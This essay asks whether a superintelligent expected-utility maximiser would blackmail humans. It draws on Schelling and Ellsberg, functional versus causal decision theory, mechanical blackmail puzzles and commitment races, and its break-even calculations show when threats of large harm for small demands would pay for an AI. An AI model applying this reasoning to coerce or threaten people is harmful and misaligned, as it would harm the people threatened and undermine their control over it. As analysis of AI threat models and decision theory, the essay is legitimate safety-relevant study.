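# Would a superintelligent expected-utility maximiser have reason to blackmail humans?

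## What a threat is and when making one pays

Economists and decision theorists usually use "blackmail" to mean any demand backed by a threat. The everyday meaning, a threat to reveal a secret unless the victim pays, is one example. In *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*, the mathematician Bill Casselman describes how the economists Thomas Schelling and Daniel Ellsberg studied how people deal with extortionate threats in the 1950s. Both worked for a time at the RAND Corporation, a research institute funded by the US Air Force, where the threats that most worried people involved nuclear weapons. More recently, people have asked the same question about a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far better than any human at planning and at predicting what others will do.

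A superintelligent expected-utility maximiser would choose the option with the highest probability-weighted value according to its own goals. Unless those goals included hurting people, it would blackmail someone only as a means to some other goal.

The argument that a superintelligence would not blackmail humans, at least those who refuse to give in, has three steps. Threats take resources to make and usually far more to carry out. Threatening someone who will act the same way regardless gains nothing. A good enough predictor knows in advance who those people are. So a superintelligence would leave them alone, and anyone who could become one of them would be safe. Versions of this reasoning appear in a puzzle about a blackmailer who predicts whether her victim will pay, and in the dispute over Roko's basilisk, a threat from an AI that does not yet exist. Whether the argument works depends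 on conditions that a little arithmetic can identify.

### Threats, offers and warnings

A threat is an announced or understood intention to harm someone unless they comply, where the harm would not otherwise be worth doing. That last condition separates a threat from a warning. Suppose a firm tells a supplier it will sue over a broken contract. If the firm expects to win more in damages than it would spend on lawyers, it would sue anyway, so this is a warning. If the suit would lose money and the firm mentions it only to frighten the supplier into paying, it is making a threat. By this definition, a man who enjoys blowing up cars and asks for $10,000 to spare yours is not making a threat, though the distinction would hardly matter to you. The argument about refusers doesn't apply to him, because he would still want to blow up your car if you refused.

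According to *Credible Commitments*, a text on bargaining between states, people who make threats lose something when the threats fail, whereas people who make promises lose something when the promises succeed. Someone whose offer of a reward is turned down has lost almost nothing, but someone whose threat is refused must either carry out the harm, at a loss to herself, or back down. Knowing who will refuse is therefore worth more to a threatener than to a trader. A threatener who can predict people's responses has no reason to threaten those who will refuse, and she can get what she wants from those who will give in while giving up almost nothing, where a trader would have to hand over the reward.

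Threats and offers both differ from simply taking things. In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the economist Thomas Schelling contrasts taking what you want with making someone give it to you, and says that violence can coerce only if the victim anticipates it and can avoid it by giving way. A blackmailer therefore needs two conditions to hold. First, getting what she wants through the target's choice must take less effort or risk than using force. A superintelligence that could take it with no effort or risk would have no use for a threat. Second, the harm must depend on whether the target complies, because a target who expects to suffer just as much after complying has no reason to comply.

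### Harm compared with what?

All of these definitions depend on a baseline, which is what would have happened otherwise. *Extortion and trade negotiations*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a discussion site for AI alignment research), models extortion as a short game. The extorter either leaves the default in place or makes a threat. If she makes a threat, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, she carries out the threat or drops it. In the post's model, this counts as extortion only if surrender is the extorter's best outcome and leaves the victim worse off than the default. Carrying out the threat must be worse for the extorter than both dropping it and the default. It must also leave the victim worse off than the default. This last condition rules out ordinary hard bargaining, since a buyer who walks out of a car showroom leaves the dealer as well off as he was before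 the buyer came in.

But people disagree about the default, often sincerely. One of the post's examples is the Cuban missile crisis. The Americans took the default to be no nuclear missiles in Cuba, while the Soviets took it to be that a country may station missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States was doing in Turkey. Another example is a photographer who sells an adulterous couple the pictures he took of them. This looks like clear blackmail if he set out to photograph them, but if they wandered into a shot of somebody else, he could say that he is charging a fee for suppressing a picture he would otherwise have used.

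Telling a threat from an offer requires a baseline, because the options alone can be identical. Suppose a stranger says "pay me $1,000 or you will have no car". If you pay, you have a car and $1,000 less. If you refuse, you keep the money and have no car. These outcomes are the same whether the stranger is threatening to blow up the car in your drive or is a dealer with a cheap car to sell. The two cases differ in what would have happened if he had never approached you, and by the time he speaks that is no longer one of your options.

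Anyone who wants to adopt a policy of refusing blackmail still has to tell threats from ordinary offers of trade. Threateners and car dealers both do best to stay away from someone they expect to refuse, so a person who refused everything would avoid threats but also go without a car.

One baseline that suits this question well is what the other party would have done if it had believed that incentives could not move you. Suppose a passer-by demands $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond. If he is an ordinary decent person who would have saved the child anyway had he thought incentives could not move you, his demand is blackmail. If the passer-by is a machine with no interest in children, it would have walked on, so its demand is an offer to trade. An agent can therefore turn its threats into offers by changing its own goals, so that it comes to want the harm or stops caring about preventing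 it. The change itself seems to be part of the blackmail, since the agent would not have bothered with it if it had expected that incentives would not move anyone. But counting it as blackmail means setting the baseline at some earlier time, and it is not obvious how far back to go. Writers on the forum LessWrong have been trying to define blackmail for about fifteen years, and the posts under its *Blackmail / Extortion* tag include one whose title describes a failed attempt.

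A rougher answer is enough for working out whether a threat is worth making. The baseline is what the threatener would do if it had no hope of changing the target's behaviour. On this usage, a state that promises to jail thieves is threatening them, and the organisers of a boycott are threatening its target. Calling something a threat here doesn't imply that it is good or bad.

### The threatener's gain

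Let B be the value of compliance to the threatener. Let q0 be the chance that the target does what the threatener wants without a threat, and q1 the chance that she does it under threat. Making the threat lowers the threatener's utility by c. If the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat with probability f, and carrying it out lowers its utility by a further C.

Without a threat, the threatener can expect q0B. With one, it can expect q1B, less the cost of making the threat, less the cost of punishment in those cases where the target refuses and the threatener goes through with it. That last item comes to (1 − q1)fC. Subtracting what it would have had anyway gives the gain from threatening:

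gain = (q1 − q0)B − (1 − q1)fC − c

An unresponsive target behaves the same whether or not anyone threatens her, so q1 = q0. The first term vanishes, leaving −(1 − q0)fC − c, which is negative whenever c is positive. So the claim that unresponsive targets yield nothing is correct when only one target is counted. But if punishing one refuser frightens ten other people into paying, that benefit has to be subtracted from C, and it can easily be large enough to make C negative. Someone who announces that she never pays, but would pay if threatened, is not unresponsive, because her q1 is well above q0.

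Setting the gain to zero and solving for q1 gives the break-even compliance rate, the chance of compliance above which making a threat pays:

break-even q1 = (q0B + fC + c) / (B + fC)

Take B = 1,000, c = 10 and q0 = 0, so that nobody hands over anything without a threat.

| Case | f | C | Break-even compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costly harm, every refusal punished | 1 | 5,000 | 83.5% |
| Costly harm, one refusal in five punished | 0.2 | 5,000 | 50.5% |
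| Cheap harm, every refusal punished | 1 | 50 | 5.7% |
| Pure bluff | 0 | any | 1% |

When punishment costs 5,000, a threatener that always punishes loses money if one target in six refuses. The five payments bring in 5,000, the single punishment costs the same amount, and making the six threats costs another 60. Prediction is decisive here because profit depends on the compliance rate among the people actually threatened, and a predictor raises that rate by leaving out likely refusers. Each false positive, a target predicted to comply who refuses, cancels the profit from about five correct predictions.

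If the threatener instead loses 50 by punishing a refuser, it comes out ahead if six people in a hundred pay. It would still rather skip anyone it knows will refuse, because it loses 60 on each of them, but it would not go to much trouble to find out who they are. If it would lose more than 60 by predicting a person's answer, and enough people pay, it does better to threaten everybody without predicting. It then threatens and punishes even determined refusers, although it gains nothing from including them in particular. The argument that refusers are safe therefore requires a threatener that can predict who will refuse and that loses less by predicting than by making a wasted threat.

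The 1% figure in the bottom row of the table applies only if the target believes the bluff. A threatener that never punishes loses only c, so it breaks even if one threat in a hundred succeeds. But a target who knows that f is zero has no reason to comply, so q1 equals q0 and the threatener ends up 10 worse off each time.

### When the target should give in

The target of a threat also has to calculate whether to comply. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in March 1959, treats coercion as a game in which the victim can resist or comply and the threatener can accept that choice or punish it. His running example is a real robbery from December 1958. A woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that she had a glass of acid and would throw it in his face, and that two men in the bank were with her. The teller gave her $3,420.

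To see whether that was sensible, score the teller's losses. Successful resistance costs him 0 and getting the acid in his face costs him 100. Complying has to fall somewhere between, or the note would not be extortion, and Casselman puts it at 20. If the teller thinks that the woman will carry out her threat with probability p, resisting costs him 100p on average. So he should comply if 100p is more than 20, which is to say if p is more than 1/5. In general, with a cost of complying L and a harm H, the target should comply when

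p > L/H

Ellsberg calls the threshold the critical risk. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960), he applies the same idea to nuclear war, defining the critical risk of an American first strike as the probability at which Soviet planners would be indifferent between striking first themselves and waiting.

The ratio explains some behaviour that might otherwise look like cowardice or bravado. The money was not the teller's, so he lost very little by complying, and when L is small, even a rather implausible threat is enough. The threat was in fact a bluff. Tim Harford's column, reposted as InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), relates that police caught the woman on a second robbery with a glass of tap water. Harford notes that a quick-thinking teller could have reasoned that throwing acid would gain her only a longer sentence. He adds that banks responded with locks and alarms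 that their staff could not override. This took the decision away from the staff, whose L was small, and made the bank less responsive to threats without relying on their courage.

Raising L makes compliance less likely. The law professor Stephen L. Carter (2011), in *The GOP*, retells another of Ellsberg's cases, in which a robber with a hand grenade demands $5,000, gets it, then notices more money in the drawer and demands that too. The teller refuses. He believes in the grenade as much as before, but complying now costs more, so the critical risk is higher. The second demand also weakens the robber's threat in a way that L/H leaves out. If there is some chance r that the harm, or an equally bad new demand, will follow even after the victim complies, then complying reduces the risk only from p to r, and the condition for complying becomes p − r > L/H.

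An example from *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on threats as a possible cause of very large-scale suffering, shows how the two sums fit together. Alice and Bob have $10,000 each and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she demands $1,000 for not pressing it. Bob's critical risk is 1,000/10,000, so he should pay if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that she will press. If Alice would certainly press after a refusal, and making the demand costs her nothing, she breaks even when a third of the Bobs she tries this on pay. If she could somehow fix her chance of pressing at 11% instead, and Bob knew it, he should still pay, and her break-even rate would drop to about 5%. The more harm a threatener can do relative to what it asks for, the smaller the chance of punishment it needs, and so the less it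 loses on average when a target refuses. A superintelligence asking for small favours under threat of enormous harm would need only a very small chance of punishment, provided that people believed the threat.

### Getting a target to believe it

The hard part of making a threat is getting the target to believe it. Once the target has refused, carrying out the threat would lose the threatener C and gain it nothing from that target, so an agent that considers only what it can still affect will not carry it out. A target who understands this will not give in. The threatener then loses c for nothing, even if the target is timid and has no policy of resisting blackmail. An expected-utility maximiser faces this problem in an especially pure form because everyone knows what sort of reasoning it uses.

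A threat is credible if the target believes the threatener will carry it out after a refusal. In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling observed that saying the United States would fight for distant allies did not make it true, and did not always convince people even when it was true. The difficulty was showing that the United States would have no choice but to fight.

Ellsberg lists four ways to make a threat plausible. The threatener can bind itself irrevocably, put up a forfeit that it will lose by backing down, leave the victim unsure what a rational threatener would do, or appear irrational or actually be so, for which his example was Hitler. The first two are commitments, steps that tie an agent to a later action even if it would then prefer another. They make the target more likely to pay, but they are expensive in the gain formula because they push f up to 1. This moves the threatener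 in the table from the bluffer's 1% to the 83.5% of someone who must spend 5,000 on every refusal. Carter remarks that a forfeit makes the risk to the blackmailer very large if the victim holds firm. Uncertainty and apparent irrationality cost less, because they only have to raise the target's estimate above the critical risk, but they are harder to manage for an agent with a reputation for calculating everything.

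Among humans, stating a threat can itself help to make it credible. *Credible Threats* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants could send one-way messages before play and others could not. The threats changed what partners expected, deterred them from taking advantage, and led to more costly punishment. The proposed explanation is that anger depends on beliefs, so if you cross me after I have told you what I will do, I am angrier and more willing to pay to hurt you. It would be odd to assume the same of a machine that maximises expected utility, unless its goals or its training had given it something that functions like anger.

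### Two ways of weighing a choice

A target's best response to a threatener who can predict her depends on what she counts as a consequence of her choice. Causal decision theory (CDT) weighs an act only by what the act would cause. The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem. In the version given in *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), you may take both of two boxes or only the opaque one. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor who is right 99% of the time foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would take both. CDT says to take both, because the prediction has already been made and taking both gets you $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. A CDT target reasons the same way about blackmail. Her answer cannot undo the threat, so she only compares the loss from complying with the expected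 harm from refusing. She complies whenever the chance of punishment exceeds the critical risk, and a threatener who can predict her knows that she will.

Functional decision theory (FDT) evaluates an act by what would follow if the agent's decision procedure produced it, including what others would have predicted. The predictor in Newcomb's problem has, in effect, already run the agent's reasoning, so an FDT agent treats the prediction as varying with her choice. Taking one box then has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrational people. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that it rewards anyone who predictably takes one box, whatever their reasons. They also claim that FDT agents resist extortion. If an agent's procedure outputs refusal, a threatener who has modelled that procedure foresees the refusal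 and has no reason to make the threat. The link between her refusal and the threatener's decision weakens gradually as the threatener's model of her gets worse, and it disappears if the threatener sends everyone the same demand without trying to predict their responses. Her refusal then doesn't affect whether she receives the demand, and she is back to comparing p with L/H.

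## A blackmailer who predicts whether her victim will pay

Mechanical blackmail is a puzzle about a blackmailer who can tell in advance whether her victim will pay. In the version by Yudkowsky and Soares, she holds information that incriminates both her and the victim. She has written a program that sends the victim a blackmail letter and then publishes the information online, at a cost of $1,000,000 to each of them, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. She wants the $1,000 but doesn't want to incriminate herself, so she runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay, and she predicts perfectly. The puzzle is whether someone who receives the letter should pay.

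The program makes the threat credible because it will carry it out after a refusal, and the blackmailer can't stop it. In the gain formula, f is therefore 1. Committing herself this way would be reckless if she had no idea who would pay, so the strategy depends on her prediction.

The puzzle comes from an earlier paper, *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), which describes an AI that has grown rich on the stock market and a researcher who has obtained its source code and can work out what it will do. The researcher threatens to release a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million, unless the AI wires the researcher $100 million within a day. The two versions have the same structure but very different amounts, which matters once the blackmailer can make mistakes.

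### Why one agent pays and another doesn't

Suppose the victim is a CDT agent and the letter has arrived. The program is already running, and nothing the victim does now will change the prediction that led the blackmailer to run it. The victim will lose $1,000 by paying or $1,000,000 by refusing, so she pays. The blackmailer ran the program because she could foresee this reasoning.

A CDT agent that foresees blackmail would gladly pay for a device that forced it to refuse, provided it could install the device early enough to cause the blackmailer to predict a refusal. Soares and Fallenstein describe a case called retro blackmail, in which it is too late to do this. The researcher already has a copy of the AI's original code and will base the prediction on that copy. Before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the AI gets a chance to rewrite itself into something that refuses.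 A CDT agent declines, because rewriting itself can't affect what the researcher finds in the old copy, and if the threat is coming anyway, it would rather be able to pay $100 million than have to lose $150 million. If it is certain that the threat is coming, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being rewritten.

An FDT agent who receives the letter considers what would happen if her decision procedure produced each answer. If it produced "pay", the blackmailer would have predicted that and run the program, and the agent would lose $1,000. If it produced "refuse", the blackmailer would have predicted that and not run the program, and the agent would lose nothing. The agent therefore refuses, and because the blackmailer can predict this, she never sends the letter.

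Soares and Fallenstein explain that the victim is choosing a policy, meaning a rule for what to do given each thing she might observe. She picks the policy that does best overall before taking her actual observation into account. This is why she reasons about a world in which nobody sent the letter even while she is holding it, which looks like ignoring the evidence. They add that, in a sense, she acts as if she can't tell whether she is really seeing the threat or is only part of the blackmailer's prediction.

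If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a victim who would refuse never has to do anything so strange, because she never gets a letter. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether the victim should pay, and that the only real question is what kind of agent she is. That seems too strong, since she may have to think the problem through to find out what kind of agent she is. But with a perfect predictor, we never see what a victim would lose by refusing.

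Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss XOR blackmail, in which an honest predictor writes to a homeowner only if her house has no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or it has termites and she won't pay. Paying can't get rid of termites, so the letter contains no threat, and CDT and FDT agents both refuse to pay. An agent who chooses whichever act would be the best news about the world pays.

### When the blackmailer makes mistakes

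Let e be the chance that the blackmailer wrongly predicts that a refuser will pay. Someone with a policy of paying always gets the letter and always loses the demand, L. Someone with a policy of refusing gets the letter with probability e and then suffers the harm, H. Refusing is the better policy when eH is less than L, which is to say when

e < L/H

With a demand of $1,000 and a harm of $1,000,000, the threshold error rate is 0.1%. At the 0.09% rate that Yudkowsky and Soares use, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000. An FDT agent therefore refuses, even in the rare case where she has received the letter and the blackmailer has clearly mispredicted her. They also write that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%, but refusing would then cost only $110 on average. They must mean 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

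The ratio L/H is again Ellsberg's critical risk. But the FDT agent compares it with the overall chance that a person with her policy suffers the harm, rather than the chance that the harm follows once the threat has arrived.

This sum assumes that everyone who would pay gets a letter. If the blackmailer has time to threaten only one payer in ten, a policy of paying costs $100 on average, and refusing is better only if fewer than one refuser in ten thousand gets a letter. Refusing protects a victim to the extent that the blackmailer threatens refusers less often than payers.

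The blackmailer gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if the victim refuses, so she needs to be more than 99.9% confident of payment. At 99% confidence, which would be superb accuracy for a human judge of character, she expects $990 in payment and $10,000 in losses. She should therefore keep the program switched off, since running it would leave her $9,010 worse off on average. Her 99.9% and the target's 0.1% measure different things, because her confidence that any one victim will pay also depends on how common refusers are among the people she is considering.

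| Demand | Harm to each side | Refusing is the better policy if e is below | Blackmailer needs confidence above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| $100 million | $150 million | 66.7% | 60% |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

The middle row uses Soares and Fallenstein's amounts. Their AI should refuse even if the researcher mistakes more than half of all refusers for payers, because paying costs it nearly as much as the crash would. But the researcher needs only 60% confidence that the AI will pay before releasing the virus, so predictions too inaccurate to make blackmail worthwhile for the first blackmailer would be accurate enough here.

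The bottom row matters more for a superintelligence, which might demand little from each person and be able to do a great deal of harm. The smaller the demand, the more accurate the predictor has to be before refusing makes sense. At an error rate of 0.09%, an FDT agent who refuses to pay $1,000 would pay $800. If the blackmailer were ten times as accurate, she could get at most $90, and if she were perfect, she could get nothing. So a more accurate blackmailer gets less from an FDT agent, although she gets more from everyone else.

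The blackmailer must also have a lot to lose. If publishing cost her just $50, she would expect to profit from a threat once she was about 5% confident that the victim would pay, much as in the earlier table's case where harm costs little. She would then send letters to far more than one refuser in a thousand, and at that rate an FDT agent pays. So an FDT agent doesn't always refuse. She refuses blackmailers who choose their victims carefully, and this one does so only because a mistake would cost her $1,000,000.

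### Should you pay once the letter has come?

Many philosophers think that refusing to pay is a mistake even when a policy of refusing has higher expected utility. Wolfgang Schwarz explains why in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post criticising a paper by Yudkowsky and Soares that he had refereed for a philosophy journal.

Suppose you have committed an indiscretion that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, so she could blackmail even someone who would refuse. You are also certain that you will never face anything similar, so refusing won't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks you would be insane not to pay. You have already been threatened, even if a person who refuses would probably have escaped the threat. He writes that "not being blackmailed isn't on the table."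 He admits that this isn't much of an objection, because Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its judgement from neutral premises.

The example is persuasive partly because the demand is tiny. One of Schwarz's commenters pointed out that if the blackmailer sometimes threatens people regardless of what they will do, an FDT agent will pay when the demand is small enough. If ruin is as bad for you as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent in your position will pay even if only one refuser in a million gets a letter. Schwarz answered that there could still be a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusing, and he is right. The blogger omnizoid has described one who picks a refuser only once in a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros), and Heighn defends FDT against this case in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*.

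It would be very hard for a victim to know that she was dealing with such a blackmailer. An FDT agent who isn't sure how good the predictor is should average the error rate over every possibility she considers, including that the predictor is a fraud who writes to everybody. With $1 set against $1,000,000, a one-in-a-million suspicion of fraud makes paying the better policy. So an FDT agent would also pay Schwarz's dollar to practically any blackmailer a person could meet. The disagreement is only about a case in which the victim is more certain of the blackmailer's skill than people ever are about such things.

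Yudkowsky and Soares often argue that FDT agents end up with more of what they want. Schwarz replies that this depends on which people you compare. Among people who already have the blackmailer's letter, those who pay do far better, but among everyone she might have considered, those who would refuse do better, because most of them never hear from her. He grants that purely selfish agents in a world like ours might do better over their lifetimes by following FDT, but he prefers to judge theories by how they handle each problem, however the agent came to face it. A defender of FDT will reply that how the agent came to face the problem is part of the problem.

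Schwarz also finds it peculiar that FDT judges refusing by scenarios in which nobody refuses. Refusing scores well because it leads to a world with no letter. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that a CDT agent's reasoning is no less strange, because when she imagines refusing a perfect predictor, she imagines the predictor being wrong. They say that both agents imagine impossible things, and that the FDT agent ends up richer. This is a good reply if the predictor is perfect. If the predictor occasionally makes mistakes, the world the CDT agent imagines is merely unlikely, and anyone who opens the letter and refuses is in that world.

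### The bomb and the gambler

William MacAskill describes a case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. The left-hand box is free but contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb there because she simulated you and concluded that you would take the right-hand box. Had she concluded that you would take the left-hand box, she would have left it empty. Her failure rate is one in a trillion trillion, and she left a note explaining all this. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will ever learn from what you do.

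An FDT agent takes the left-hand box and burns to death. The calculation is the same as in the blackmail case, with $100 as the demand. Given that failure rate, paying is the better policy only if burning to death is worse for you than losing a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks this refutes FDT, because any decision theory should satisfy a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: when you know for certain what each option will give you, you should take the best one. In *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory*, Heighn accepts that FDT recommends taking the box with the bomb, but says that this is the right choice and that a decision theory doesn't have to satisfy Guaranteed Payoffs.

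Abram Demski, who works on decision theories of this family, gives a fuller reply in the comments under MacAskill's post. He thinks we should judge a policy by how well we would expect it to do given the probabilities stated in the problem, before we learn the outcome. The bomb case gives someone who takes the left-hand box odds of a trillion trillion to one in favour of saving $100. Complaining about the bomb afterwards is like making a very good bet, losing, and concluding that the bet was foolish. The comparison is helpful but not quite fair, because the person looking at the bomb can still take the other box, whereas a gambler who has seen the dice can't take back his stake.

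MacAskill objected to this standard when he saw it in a draft. In his example, you used to think you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus, but after tasting both you find you prefer hummus. He says that going by your earlier beliefs, you should choose avocado, which is absurd. Demski replies that the best policy by those earlier beliefs is to choose whichever you turn out to like, so you take the hummus. In ordinary cases, then, sticking to the best policy and responding to the evidence lead to the same choice. They lead to different choices when somebody has predicted how you would respond and acted on the prediction, as in blackmail.

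Some defenders of FDT offer a different reason for refusing after receiving the letter. If the blackmailer predicts by simulating her victims, you might be the simulation, and your refusal would then stop her from threatening the real you. Schwarz replies that he is quite sure he is real. A commenter on MacAskill's post points out that a selfish person would still pay, whichever she thought more likely. If she is a simulation that will end as soon as she chooses, her choice makes no difference to her, and if she is real, refusing ruins her. Another commenter replies that even a selfish person would have wanted to bind herself beforehand to refusing. That is true, but it is of little use to someone who has received the letter without having bound herself.

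FDT agents also give money to people who can't threaten them. In an example from the discussion under Schwarz's post, Alice pays Fred $20 for walking her dog and later asks for $9 back. She convinces him that she would have paid only $10 if she hadn't worked out that FDT would require him to return the $9. Under FDT, Fred compares having $11 if he returns the money with having $10 if he doesn't, so he returns it, even though he already has the $20. The reasoning that lets an FDT agent refuse a threat also makes him pay for a favour he has already received. Someone who wants something from an FDT agent may therefore do better to give him something first.

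### Rational people and useful dispositions

MacAskill proposes assessing acts and dispositions separately. A causal decision theorist can then hold that paying is the rational act once the threat has been made, but that it is best to be disposed to refuse if you are likely to meet blackmailers. Someone with that disposition who refuses acts irrationally, but from a disposition it was rational to have. Demski thinks this concedes too much. A CDT agent who could choose how to make future decisions would often choose to follow FDT, and Demski finds it odd for a theory of rational choice to recommend replacing itself.

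The debate continues, though much of it is now about terminology. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, from June 2026, argues that decision theories are about which choices are wise, and that which dispositions are best to have, or how best to program an AI, are separate questions. A post from July 2026, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, proposes accepting this and giving the study of those questions its own name. In *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory*, from the same month, a published decision theorist who accepts a version of FDT says that these puzzles are the old debate about paying blackmailers, with a predictor added.

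Schwarz points out that a CDT agent will also refuse to pay if she is so proud or vengeful that she would rather suffer along with the blackmailer than give in. Her refusal is consistent with CDT because she considers paying the worse outcome. In the mechanical blackmail case, her pride would have to be worth more than $999,000 to her, the difference between the harm and the demand. A blackmailer who can see that it is will leave her alone, just as she leaves an FDT agent alone.

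The two agents behave differently if the blackmailer makes more mistakes. At an error rate of 0.11%, the FDT agent pays, while the proud agent keeps refusing and loses $1,100 on average, a loss she is presumably happy to accept. Pride is a cruder protection, but people actually have it. One of Schwarz's commenters complained that altering what an agent wants dodges the problem, because a decision theory is supposed to take the agent's goals as given. That is a reasonable complaint if you are looking for the correct theory of rational choice, but a proud victim would still refuse to pay the blackmailer.

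### What the blackmailer needs to know

The argument that a superintelligence would leave refusers alone depends on whether a known refusal removes the blackmailer's motive, not on whether refusing is rational. So Schwarz and MacAskill can reject FDT entirely and still accept that a careful blackmailer avoids people who won't pay. Schwarz starts from this point. In his version of the story, the blackmailer wouldn't blackmail the victim if she knew he would irrationally expose her at his own expense.

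It also doesn't matter to the blackmailer how she makes her predictions, as long as they are accurate, but it matters to an FDT agent. MacAskill imagines a predictor in Newcomb's problem who knows only that Scots tend to take one box and English people tend to take both. This predictor hasn't modelled anyone's reasoning, so on the most natural reading an FDT agent treats the match between the prediction and her own choice as a mere correlation, and chooses as CDT would. If a blackmailer predicted in the same way, from nationality or age, an FDT agent would have no reason to refuse and would pay. A proud person would still refuse, and the blackmailer would still avoid proud people if her statistics identified them well enough.

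The dispute about rationality does bear on who would refuse to pay. If Schwarz is right, perfectly rational people without much pride will pay, and an accurate predictor will know this. Believing in FDT doesn't protect you either if you would lose your nerve when the letter came, and most of us would probably hand over the dollar in Schwarz's example.

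## What happens when the threatener or the target commits first

A careful blackmailer leaves refusers alone because she foresees their refusal and adapts to it. But a threatener could copy the refuser's tactic by committing to punish every refusal before considering how anyone will respond, leaving the target to adapt. It is hard to see why this commitment couldn't benefit a threatener if committing to refuse can benefit a target.

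### The game of chicken

Game theorists usually study this clash with the game of chicken. Two drivers speed towards each other, and a driver who swerves alone loses face. Suppose the payoffs are as follows, with yours first.

| | The other driver swerves | The other driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| You swerve | 0, 0 | −1, 5 |
| You go straight | 5, −1 | −100, −100 |

Going straight is your better choice only if you are more than about 95% sure that the other driver will swerve. If you see him throw his steering wheel out of the window, you know he can't swerve, so you will lose 1 if you swerve and 100 if you go straight. A threatener that has bound itself to punish refusals is like the driver without a wheel, and so is a target who has bound herself to refuse. If both have bound themselves, she refuses and the threatener carries out the threat, which is the equivalent of a crash.

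In the game of Chicken, a driver who commits to going straight wins if the other sees the commitment in time and can still swerve. But nothing in the game determines which driver will commit. Whenever one driver goes straight and the other swerves, neither could have done better by changing only their own choice. Any argument that the target should commit and the threatener should adapt becomes an argument for the opposite if the names are swapped.

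Blackmail has less symmetrical payoffs than chicken, but the reasoning about commitment is just as symmetrical. The target adopts a policy of refusing and the threatener adopts a policy of punishing refusal, each assuming that the other will foresee the policy and back down. FDT doesn't settle which side backs down, because both can use it to choose a policy. If both reason as though they were choosing first while the other watched, the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. Simulating each other doesn't obviously help either, because each simulation would have to contain the other agent's simulation, and so on without end, so each agent has to stop at some point and choose.

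DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict on the whole, but thinks the usual arguments for this are overconfident. That seems right, because the arguments show that there is a stable outcome without threats, but there is also one in which targets give in.

The amounts at stake can still favour one side. A threatener that commits without looking at its targets makes a profit if the share of them who give in exceeds the break-even compliance rate. In the earlier example, where a successful threat brought in 1,000 and each threat cost 10 to make, that rate was about five in six if a punishment cost 5,000, but only about six in a hundred if it cost 50. Such a threatener may also threaten a target who would refuse. If the demand is $1,000 and the harm is $1,000,000, refusing becomes the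 worse policy for her once more than one in a thousand of the threateners she might meet commit without looking. Low punishment costs and small demands therefore both favour the threatener's commitment, and a superintelligence might well be able to achieve both.

### A predictor that loses to a simpler opponent

Being able to learn about an opponent can be a disadvantage. *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, a review of Schelling's best-known book, retells his story of two parachutists who must meet to collect a prize. One of them deliberately breaks his radio so that it can transmit but not receive. He then sits on his hill while the other, who can't argue with him, spends two days climbing rocks and crossing streams to reach it. The second man learns that the break was deliberate only after they have split the prize.

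Something similar happens in chicken if one driver is a perfect predictor and the other is an ordinary person who knows this. She reasons that if she goes straight, the predictor will foresee it and swerve, because losing 1 is better than losing 100. So she goes straight and gets 5, and the predictor swerves and loses 1. It would have done better if it could have convinced her that it wasn't predicting her choice.

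This is the argument that refusers are safe, with the superintelligence as the predictor. It assumes that the superintelligence can't avoid adapting to the refuser, but perhaps it can, by choosing not to predict what she will do until it has committed itself. The post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed this as a way for a superintelligence to resist influence from agents it might simulate. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now claims only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from turning into a disaster.

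A superintelligence that commits to a threat without predicting the target's response can't avoid threatening people who would refuse, so it needs a compliance rate above break-even among everyone it threatens. But it also gets payments from some people who would have refused a predictor. These include agents that follow functional decision theory (FDT) and face small demands, because their refusal can't influence whether a threatener with no model of them makes the threat.

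An FDT agent might object that the superintelligence stopped looking because it expected agents like her to pay. In that case, its decision not to look depended on her policy, so she has a reason to refuse after all.

### Racing to commit

If the advantage goes to whoever commits before learning about the other, both sides have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their options came about in *The "Commitment Races" problem*. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in without retaliating, and cowards because they give in to credible threats unless they are worried enough about their reputation.

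An agent commits "first" here if the other agent learns of its commitment while still able to adapt to it. This may not match the order in time, because each agent learns about the other at its own pace. An agent would usually choose better commitments if it thought for longer, but thinking longer also makes it more likely to discover a commitment that it will then have to accommodate, so it commits too early.

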